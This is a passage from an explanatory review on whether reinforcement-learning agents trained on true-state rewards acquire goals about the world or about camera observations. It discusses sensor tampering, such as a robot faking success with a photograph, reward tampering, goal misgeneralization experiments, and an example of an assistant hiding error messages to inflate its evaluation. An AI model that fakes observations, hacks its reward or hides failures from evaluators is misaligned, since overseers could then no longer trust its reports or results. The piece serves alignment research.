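# Whether training on true-state rewards instills goals about the world or about observations

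## What would it mean for a goal to be about the world or about observations?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a number called the reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to make behavior that led to more reward more likely. In robotics, this training often happens in a simulator, a physics program that represents the robot, the table and the objects on it as lists of numbers. The simulator can compute the reward from those numbers, so it rewards the agent for what is actually true in the simulated world. The agent usually receives only camera images.

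Such an agent might come to pursue the state of the world that earned the reward, the images that accompanied it, the reward itself, or nothing unified enough to count as a goal. The difference starts to matter when the robot leaves the simulator, because a real robot's reward has to come through sensors, and an agent can sometimes change what a sensor registers without changing what the sensor is meant to measure.

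### States, observations and two kinds of reward

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each time step the world is in some state s, which in a simulator means the full list of positions, velocities and contacts. The agent receives only an observation o, which depends on s, and chooses an action a. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. The policy is the trained function that picks the action. It generally takes in the whole history, π(a | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), because a single image does not show everything, such as how fast a block is sliding. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) states the general rule that under partial observation the best policy depends on past observations and actions.

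*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post that breaks the POMDP into its components, describes a map from environment states to observations. Several states can produce the same observation, as often happens for humans and for a robot with one camera. An agent that could see everything would get a different observation from each state.

True-state reward, R(s), is computed from the simulator's record of the state, while sensor reward, R(o), is computed from a measurement. In both cases, training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) compares the two. Its true reward is positive when the state is in a set of states close enough to the target. Its proxy reward is positive when the observation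 is in some set of observations, and a false positive is a case where the proxy is positive but the state is outside the target set. In a simple reaching task with randomly flipped rewards, the agent could still learn when the proxy missed a very large share of its successes. Its performance fell sharply as false positives rose, because a false positive keeps drawing the agent back to a place where the task is not done.

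Suppose a robot arm's job is to put a block in a bin. In the simulator, R(s) is 1 when the block's coordinates fall inside the bin and 0 otherwise. The policy receives only the image from an overhead camera. The block's coordinates aren't available on the real robot, so an image classifier computes the reward from the same camera's image, returning 1 when its score for "block in bin" exceeds a threshold. Sensor tampering here would mean sliding a picture of the block in the bin under the camera, so that the classifier returns a reward of 1 while the block is still on the table.

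Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a gridworld version of the trick, in which an agent that earns reward for gathering diamonds can add fake diamonds to its own view. They note that when a picture is held in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture breaks the relationship between the camera's image and the feature that matters for the task. So they write the observation as o = O(s; θ), where s now stands for the task-relevant features (such as whether the block is in the bin) and θ for how those features show up in the image. Some variation in θ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means pushing θ outside the range that the designers intended.

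Tampering with a classifier's inputs is only one way to fool it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, with reward from a learned model that scored frames of the robot's behaviour against the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which the robot opened a different drawer and failed rose by 10.9. Every image showed the drawers accurately, and the fault lay in how the reward model scored the images.

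### Where robots get their reward

Roboticists use simulator state for reward because it is readily available. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists exact link velocities, contact forces, object poses and terrain shape among the quantities that a simulator exposes and a physical robot cannot measure directly. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm a reward of 1 when the block lay within a set distance of its target position and 0 otherwise, which is nearly the rule in the bin example. Newer systems use more of the state. In *TwinBridge*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of five laboratory tasks and read contact, alignment and insertion directly from the simulator, so they could reward carrying a centrifuge tube towards its holder only once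 the gripper had secured it.

True-state reward can only depend on variables the simulator tracks, though, so a simulator without a variable for dirt cannot reward an agent for a clean table. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts the distance to an object, which follows from the poses, with cleanliness, which needs other evidence.

None of this works on a real workbench, where there are no coordinates to look up. Lin and colleagues describe people putting a motion sensor on a door handle to tell whether the door has opened, fixing motion-capture markers to objects, placing everything on scales, or having a second arm hold the object so that its position can be calculated from the gripper's. These setups take time and money, and they work badly for rope, cloth or food. The equipment is also usually available only during training, so a method that needs the true state for its reward has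 to stop learning when the robot leaves the simulator or the instrumented laboratory.

For learning to continue, something has to judge success from the remaining sensors, usually from images. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a yes-or-no classifier for each task and used its output as the reward. With human demonstrations and corrections, their real arms reached near-perfect success on tasks such as fitting a timing belt after one to two and a half hours of training. *PAKT* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.85, and to 0 otherwise. The classifier over the bin can work the same way.

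Such a check can be wrong even when nobody is trying to fool it. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) calls an episode a "false success" when the robot's own check indicates success but the task failed. It identifies these episodes by comparing the check with simulator state that the detector never receives. A policy trained against a classifier can also learn to seek out the classifier's mistakes, as *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warned.

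### What reaches the policy and what does not

The true state can also enter training through a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy and use its estimates to work out which actions turned out better than expected, so that they can shift the policy towards those actions. The critic is used only during training, so it can have the full state even when the policy does not. Pinto and colleagues brought this arrangement to image-based robot learning, giving simulator state to the critic and camera images to the policy, and it is still in use. *One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the policy receives camera images and about fifteen readings from the robot's own joints and gripper, while the critic receives object poses and velocities.

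So the block's coordinates shape the policy without being one of its inputs. They determine which actions training reinforces, through the reward and perhaps the critic, but the trained policy is still a function from images to actions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* cautions against accidentally including a contact label or an exact velocity in the policy's inputs, because the real robot will not have that information.

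State and image may differ little in training. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that in the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, each image gave a virtually complete and unobstructed view of the workspace, so the images were in effect a bulky encoding of the state. If the image always matches the state in training, we cannot tell from success in training whether the policy's goal is about the state or the image.

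Whether the policy receives its own reward is a separate design choice, and conventions differ. Theorists often make the reward part of the observation. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for example, defines a reinforcement-learning agent whose observations each pair an ordinary percept with a reward, and whose utility is that reward. Marangola and colleagues' policy receives no reward signal. In *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021), a classifier's confidence score serves as both the reward and part of the robot policy's input. Sun and colleagues take an intermediate approach, giving a running record of credited progress to the critics but not to the policy. In the block example, the policy receives only the image.

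### Four things the arm might have learned

*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes two senses of "goal": the success metric by which a trainer scores an agent, and the target state that the agent itself steers towards. R(s) is a goal only in the first sense. Designers can't directly give an agent a goal in the second sense; the agent acquires one in training, if at all. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives an example in which the designers want one apricot on a plate, but the agent receives a video feed and a signal from a person pressing a button.

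There are at least four candidates for what the arm has acquired. A world-directed goal is a disposition to bring about a state of the world, here the block being in the bin, even if the observations show something else. An observation-directed goal is a disposition to bring about certain observations, here the image of a full bin, whatever produces them. A reward-directed goal is a disposition to get high reward from whatever process the agent believes computes it. The fourth candidate is a bundle of habits: reach for the block-coloured patch, close the gripper, carry the block towards the dark rectangle, let go. In ordinary training all four put the block in the bin. The table shows what each would do on the real robot in two situations where the image does not match the block's actual position.

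| What training instilled | Block on the table, picture of a full bin within reach | Block on the table, and the policy has watched someone slide the picture under the camera |
|---|---|---|
| World-directed goal | Moves the block | Removes the picture, or moves the block anyway |
| Observation-directed goal | Uses the picture, if that is easier or surer than moving the block | Leaves everything as it is |
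| Reward-directed goal | Uses the picture if it believes that the classifier sets the reward; moves the block if it believes that coordinates do | Leaves everything as it is, or moves the block, depending on the same belief |
| Bundle of habits | Probably moves the block, because a loose block has always set off reaching | Probably stops, because a full bin has never called for further movement |

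The bundle of habits looks world-directed in the first situation and observation-directed in the second, so one test would not identify it. In the second situation, the arm also has to see the picture being put in place. An arm with a world-directed goal would stop too if it were switched on afterward, because it would be wrong about where the block was. The observation-directed arm differs in that it accepts the picture even though it has every reason to expect the block to be somewhere else.

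An AI with a reward-directed goal acts on its beliefs about where its rewards come from, and those beliefs can change after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how an AI that never had a chance to tamper in training might later reason about the source of its rewards and reinterpret them as the output of one particular mechanism that it can now reach. As long as such an AI believed it was in the simulator, it would be indistinguishable from one with a world-directed goal.

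According to an old view in robotics, habits are all an agent needs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) traces this view to Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, with no explicit representation of the world. The paper argues against this for general agents by proving that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can extract from its policy an approximate model of how its environment works. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and do not observe the full state. Neither theorem covers a robot arm with a single task, and a bundle of habits seems to me a fair description of many such arms.

 

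Put more plainly, habits may be all that many such arms have.

### Acting on images without aiming at them

The policy's only input is images, but its goal need not be about images. Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. They are out of sight and he hears nothing, so he infers that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from a mental model that he built out of observations. He still cares about the dogs themselves, and he would act to avoid a delusion about how they are doing.

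He turns this into a formula. Let h be the agent's history of observations and actions, q the model of the environment that it has learned from h, and z a possible history of the model's hidden states. The utility of h is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z), summed over z.

The agent computes everything on the right from its history and its learned model, but the utility depends on hidden states. In the block example, the hidden state is the block's position, which the agent infers and never observes directly.

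Suppose that the arm drops the block one time in ten and that the picture fools the classifier 99 times in a hundred. An agent that ranks actions by the probability that the block ends up in the bin gives 0.9 to moving the block and 0 to the picture. An agent that ranks them by the probability of a full-bin image gives 0.9 to moving the block and 0.99 to the picture. The two agents can have the same camera, history and model of what the picture would do, and differ only in which of the model's predictions they act on. A good world model therefore does not make a goal world-directed, because the observation-directed agent also needs one to predict that the picture will work.

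Hibbard proved for a small example that an agent of his kind would not tamper with its observations. The agent could overwrite them, but its utility depended on guessing a hidden variable, and overwriting would have made its guesses worse. He acknowledges that this protection can fail in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model needs no further observations and so places no extra value on keeping them accurate. He also wrote the utility function himself, whereas a trained policy has no such function written into it. His argument therefore shows that an agent limited to observations can have a goal about the world, but not whether training on R(s) would produce one.

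### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The question of whether the arm would tamper can be about a policy that is still learning from reward or about a frozen one, which is used after training without further updates. Marangola and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them frozen on a real arm. The selected policies pushed a T-shaped block into place in 76.7% of real trials, compared with 99.3% in simulation, and inserted a peg in 66.7%, compared with 82.3%. Such failures are not evidence of a wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing something that matched the intended goal only in training, and an arm that fumbles a peg may simply lack the skill to insert it.

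With a frozen policy the classifier need not even exist. Whether the arm reaches for the picture depends on what the simulator instilled, and in the simulator the picture would have earned nothing, because no movement of the arm can alter the coordinate check. (Software bugs are an exception. Everitt and colleagues mention versions of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves run arbitrary code from inside the game.)

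After training their policy in the simulated copy, Sun and colleagues continued training it on the real robot for up to 25 minutes per task. They computed the reward from the predictions of a fixed visual model and had a human operator ready to step in. The policy reached an average success rate of 98%. This setup could reward tampering, although the experiment did not test for it. If a robot arm trained this way happened to slide a convincing picture under the camera, the reward would go up and the next updates would make that move more likely, whatever goal the policy had when it left the simulator. Everitt and colleagues likewise argue that tampering can arise when an agent optimizes its reward in the same environment in which the reward is computed.

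A policy could therefore leave the simulator with a world-directed goal, pass every test while its weights are frozen, and still start tampering after learning from the classifier. How likely this is depends on the incentives that sensor reward creates and on whether the arm ever tries using the picture.

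## Why can training success not show which goal was learned?

A robot arm that drops the block in the bin on every attempt is clearly competent, but its success doesn't show whether its goal is to put the block in the bin or to make the camera image show the block there. Its behavior can reveal which goal it learned only when the image doesn't match the block's actual position, and training may include no such cases.

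### Identical rewards, identical updates

The coordinate check B(s) sets the true-state reward, and the camera check F(o) sets the sensor reward. Each returns 1 for a full bin and 0 otherwise. If B(sₜ) = F(oₜ) at every step of every training episode, including the clumsy early ones, then each episode has the same total reward under both checks, Σ γᵗB(sₜ) = Σ γᵗF(oₜ), and the average over episodes is also the same.

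The updates match as well. A standard algorithm, the policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Gₜ, summed over t,

where hₜ is the history up to step t and Gₜ is the total reward from that step on. The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Gₜ sets how far to move. Reward enters only through Gₜ. So if two copies of the arm start with the same weights and the same random numbers, and one trains on B while the other trains on F, they remain the same network, weight for weight. True-state reward has taught the first copy nothing that an accurate camera check did not teach the other.

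For the same reason, training success cannot show which goal the policy learned. In these situations, a world-directed policy and an equally skilled observation-directed policy choose the same actions, earn the same return and get the same reinforcement for each action, so the reward favours neither.

The tie extends beyond these two goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares predictions that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, acquire a patchwork of context-dependent habits, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction has the same justification, that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

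In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every distribution of situations that training covers. They prove that if the goals diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training, then it may output one that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Actual methods have inductive biases that favor some optimal agents over others, so the theorem does not establish how often they produce an agent with the wrong goal.

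More data of the same kind would not show which goal was learned. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what an observer could infer about a reward function from the exact return of every possible trajectory from the starting states. The observer could not detect two kinds of change to the reward function. One shifts reward between earlier and later steps without affecting the total. The other is any change to the reward for transitions that the agent cannot reach. If no movement of the simulated arm can put a picture under the camera, B and F differ only on unreachable transitions, and no number of simulated episodes will distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues add that when someone learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another with very different reachable states, the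 result depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

### Occlusion, noise and fakes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The first is harmless, because the reward functions differ only in their units, like pay in dollars or in cents, and lead to the same behaviour in every environment. The second arises when reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the experimenter observed the agent, but to different behaviour in some others. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and they show that an experimenter who can freely choose further environments can eliminate it with a small number of experiments.

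A useful environment for the arm has distinguishing episodes, in which the two goals lead to different actions and different rewards. Occlusion can produce such episodes. Suppose the bin's wall hides the near corner from the camera, and the arm can drop the block there in 10 steps or in the visible far corner in 14. If the arm gets a single reward of 1 on success and γ is 0.99, the discounted true-state reward is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 for the near corner and 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.869 for the far one. An observation-directed policy goes to the far corner and loses about 4% of the reward available. If both corners took 10 steps, it would lose nothing, so the episode would not distinguish the two goals.

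Random sensor noise separates the two goals only if the arm can respond to it or influence it, for example by stopping work when a glitch briefly shows a full bin. Suppose instead that the image is wrong with probability q whatever the arm does. A policy that puts the block in the bin with probability p then produces a full-bin image with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. If q is below one half, this rises with p, so putting the block in the bin is still the best action under both goals, even though the two rewards disagree in some episodes.

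The clearest test is an episode in which a picture of a full bin lies within the arm's reach, so the arm can use it to fake the image. Using the picture gives a true-state reward of 0 and a sensor reward of 1.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse both occlusion and fakes in a setting where people judge an AI's work from partial observations. They compare the return that an evaluator would estimate with the actual return. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if, compared with a reference policy, it has a higher estimated return and increases the average overestimate. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces the average underestimate but lowers the actual return. In their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant commits deceptive inflation if it hides error messages, and overjustification if it proves that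 it did the work by turning on long logs that the user would rather not read. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises estimated but not actual return must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a policy that maximises actual but not estimated return. The picture under the camera is an example of deceptive inflation, and the detour to the far corner is an example of overjustification.

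### A gap of 0.0008

Suppose that the arm succeeds honestly in 80% of episodes, and that a share e of episodes offers a picture that always fools the camera check. A world-directed policy ignores the picture and averages 0.8. An observation-directed policy uses the picture whenever it can, earns no true-state reward in those episodes, and averages 0.8(1 − e). Under sensor reward the order reverses, because the picture now earns 1 and the observation-directed policy averages 0.8(1 − e) + e, or 0.8 + 0.2e. With e = 0.001 the averages are:

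| Policy | True-state reward | Sensor reward |
|---|---|---|
| World-directed | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| Observation-directed | 0.7992 | 0.8002 |

The standard error of a mean over N pass-or-fail episodes is √(0.8 × 0.2 / N), which is 0.0004 for a million episodes, so the gap of 0.0008 in true-state reward is about two standard errors. If each policy had its own million episodes, both means would be noisy, and the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. A gap this small would not be noticeable on a training curve.

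Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount. In practice, training stops when the average return is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they show that if the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy within the tolerance will pursue the proxy at the expense of the true goal after deployment. In the block example, the observation-directed arm would fall within a tolerance of 0.001.

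They also measured how many distinguishing levels training needed in three maze games. In one, a simulated mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced agents that pursued the proxy, such as reaching the corner, until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of the mix in two of the games and around 1% in the third. Their remedy, minimax-regret training, has an adversary pick the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible performance. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already seen a large improvement in the platform game CoinRun when 2% of the levels were distinguishing (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

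### Whether the arm ever tries the picture

Rare faking episodes can still affect what an agent learns, even though these thresholds are far above one in a thousand, because the algorithm updates on the outcome of each episode rather than on the gap in averages. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.8 and the fake gets a reward of 0, the update against using the picture scales with the difference of 0.8, which is a thousand times the gap in averages. Under sensor reward, the same fake does 0.2 better than predicted, so the update makes using the picture more likely. A million episodes include about 1,000 chances to fake. In those episodes, the world-directed policy succeeds about 800 times and the observation-directed policy never does.

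All of this requires the arm to try the picture. Let p be the probability that it does so when it has the chance. The expected true-state reward in such an episode is then 0.8(1 − p). If p is a logistic function of a parameter θ, as in the simplest softmax policy, the reward's gradient with respect to θ is −0.8p(1 − p). This gradient is −0.2 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0. At p = 0.001 it is about −0.0008, and the arm would use the picture roughly once in the whole million episodes.

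If a policy with a goal about its observations understood that the picture could satisfy that goal, it would use the picture at the first opportunity, lose reward, and begin to change. Training doesn't correct a policy that hasn't discovered this trick or has never had a chance to use it, so such a policy can have a goal about images and still have a perfect training record.

Theorists have found the same limitation in policy-gradient methods generally. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that a small gradient can mean either that a policy is close to optimal or that it rarely visits the states where it could do better. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves convergence to an optimal policy, assuming training has some chance of starting in each state. If training never visits a state, the policy's choices there get no gradient.

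The factor p(1 − p) also makes faking hard to unlearn once it is established. At p = 0.999 the gradient is again about −0.0008, because the arm almost never takes the honest route. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which a softmax policy can stay near a poor choice, even with exact gradients, for a number of steps inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. An arm that had learned to fake under sensor reward might therefore keep faking long after its trainers switched to true-state reward.

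The simplest versions of these results treat the choices in each state as separate entries in a table. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so ordinary episodes also change what the arm would do the first time it encounters a picture, and the reward does not determine the direction of that change. Weight sharing is probably partly why the maze agents needed so many levels that distinguished the goals. In the cheese game, most levels kept reinforcing the walk to the corner and gave the mouse no reason to look for cheese anywhere else.

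Agents sometimes learn the wrong goal even when their training includes the relevant experience. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which agents earn reward for apples and need shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although picking up a shield had never earned them reward in training. Pursuing shields had worked well enough while monsters were around. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and did not show this preference for shields.

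Some of the other candidates also remain tied in faking episodes. A world-directed policy, a reward-directed policy that believes it is in the simulator, and an arm that has only acquired a habit of avoiding flat, glossy objects all earn 0.8.

### Why a single image cannot be graded

Sensor reward can be 1 for a fake, and Turner (2019) argues in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* that a better judge of images would not be enough to fix this. He imagines a wise person who thinks about each camera image for as long as necessary and then rates it. This person still could not rate an all-black image without knowing what else was going on, or an image of people dying without knowing whether it was real. Many states of the world produce the same image, so a single image does not contain enough information to grade the outcome. In the block example, any function of that one image, including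 F, gives the same reward to a full bin and to a perfect photograph of one.

Whether such a reward produces good behaviour depends on what the agent can do. Turner considers a reward for the number of blue pixels in view. It might lead an agent to look at blue objects, but the agent would earn more by showing itself a solid blue image forever, if it can. In a summary of the post, Rohin Shah imagines using a reward for seeing blue to get a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room. That might work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but badly if it also has a paintbrush and blue paint. Turner concludes that a reward function can only be judged together with an environment. In a reply to a reader, he also argues that if the designer can choose only among weighted sums of the camera's colour values, every choice except zero leads to disaster when an ideal optimizer maximizes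 it.

The argument has limits, most of which Turner states. It assumes a farsighted agent that can work out the best policy. It probably weakens when observations are rich, and it does not apply when the agent can observe the whole state. Basing the reward on a few recent observations does not help much. If the reward depends on the last four frames, a photograph that slid into place five frames ago looks just like a full bin. Turner exempts methods where people grade whole sequences of observations, since someone watching the full video could see the arm fetch the photograph.

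That exemption applies only if the fake is visible somewhere in the sequence. In Lang and colleagues' model, evaluators compare whole sequences. Their choices still do not determine the true return in the example with hidden error messages, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. In the example with long logs, their choices do determine the true return if the learning system knows how the evaluators form their beliefs.

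Turner no longer endorses the post, because he now sees reward as something that shapes an agent's thinking and not as a specification of its goal. The point about information still holds, because two states with the same image have the same R(o), so sensor reward cannot reinforce what the agent did in one more than in the other.

### What true-state reward repairs

True-state reward fixes the grading: while the block is still on the table, even a perfect photograph earns nothing.

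Two theorems by Friedl and colleagues suggest how much true-state reward helps. They concern an AI that answers questions and earns reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every AI that performs optimally across situations will give the answers the evaluator would accept rather than the ones the AI believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an AI but need not. A camera check that accepts photographs as the real scene during training is an evaluator with learnable mistakes. Replacing it with true-state reward means that an optimal agent may still learn to give the answers the evaluator would accept, but is no longer certain to.

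The remaining risk comes from how the policy generalizes. An arm that has watched the photograph arrive has enough information to treat the photograph differently from a full bin, but it may have had no training episode that taught it to. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training, but such a proxy is not sufficient. They think whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, and they expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or supply reward more often than the intended objective does.

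## Which of two correlated goals do trained agents pursue?

Researchers have studied this question by training agents in video games and mazes where two things always appear together, such as a coin and the wall behind it, then separating the two and seeing which one the agent goes to. The reward is accurate throughout, so a faulty reward function can't explain why an agent goes to the wrong one.

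### Coins, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin probably influenced it a little. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much better at reaching it, and raising that share improved the results further.

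An agent can learn to pursue something that correlates with the rewarded goal even when the two don't coincide perfectly in training. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner. Heading for the corner was now an imperfect strategy even in training, but the agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

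In a third game, Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. The game also displays collected keys as icons in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those icons and left the remaining chests unopened. This is about as close as these experiments come to a choice between an object and its image, but the behavior looks more like a confused habit than a preference for images, since reaching an icon had never achieved anything.

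An agent that misses the coin might simply be lost. To separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path that a policy takes. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other treats it as a device d that follows fixed rules without any aim:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) η(R), summed over R

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) η(d), summed over d

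Here η is the prior probability of each candidate. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the test reward is low and the agent explanation gives the observed paths a higher probability on average. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in games like CoinRun, researchers diagnose goal misgeneralization by watching what the agent does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check in their mazes. They scored each policy on the proxy goal and found that policies that failed at the true goal could still reach the proxy.

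### The policy and its critic learned different things

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates future reward. They ran it on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate peaked at the wall, so a policy pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped there. The policy instead walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. So the policy had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

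Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could learn the wrong goal even if its critic estimates the value of every state perfectly. This matters for the robot arm because its critic may receive the block's coordinates during training. Coordinates can make the critic's estimates more accurate, but the policy still has to learn from those estimates which features of the image to act on, and these can differ from what the critic uses.

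### When the reward is in plain view

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that could observe its own reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order that changed each episode, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a scripted bot often accompanied the agent and visited the spheres in the right order. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, but following the bot was a very good way to earn it.

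The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information to notice the problem. A competent agent pursuing reward would have stopped following after a few penalties. This agent had apparently learned to follow its partner, and including reward in its observations did not make reward its goal.

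In another example, nobody changed the environment. An agent that learned continuously, without resets, earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always brought more reward, so its experience fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A more skilled agent reaches situations that a clumsy one never does, and an arm that has just become good at handling loose objects could encounter its first usable picture in the same way.

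The researchers found the sphere-following failure in an existing agent, but they designed many of their other examples to produce this kind of failure. They acknowledge that such examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but give little evidence of how often this happens.

### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that position gave no clue. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This might mean that such agents pursue colour more than shape.

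In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked into why and found a more complicated explanation, which partly involved image processing. Shrinking the picture for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and simplified the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents.

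A digital image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent trained to reach a yellow line can find it using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earns the same reward whichever it uses. The difference affects its behaviour only when the colours change. In one test, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line. Many chose the line and others the gem, probably because a green line looks just like the original goal in the green grid and is missing from the red one. When the line was red instead, most of the agents chose the gem. The researchers attribute this difference to background textures that were unevenly spread across the three grids. With plain black backgrounds, the two tests gave much more similar results.

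The grid an agent relied on didn't fully explain its preferences. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. These agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the selection of training levels. A test of one trained agent can therefore be a poor guide to what the same training would produce with a different seed.

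### 108 agents and 276 choices

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. Their agents saw an 8-by-8 maze as a 128-by-128-pixel colour image and processed it with a 4.8-million-parameter convolutional network, a standard type of network for images. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1, and each move that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal object or after 200 steps.

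The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all.

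For testing, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

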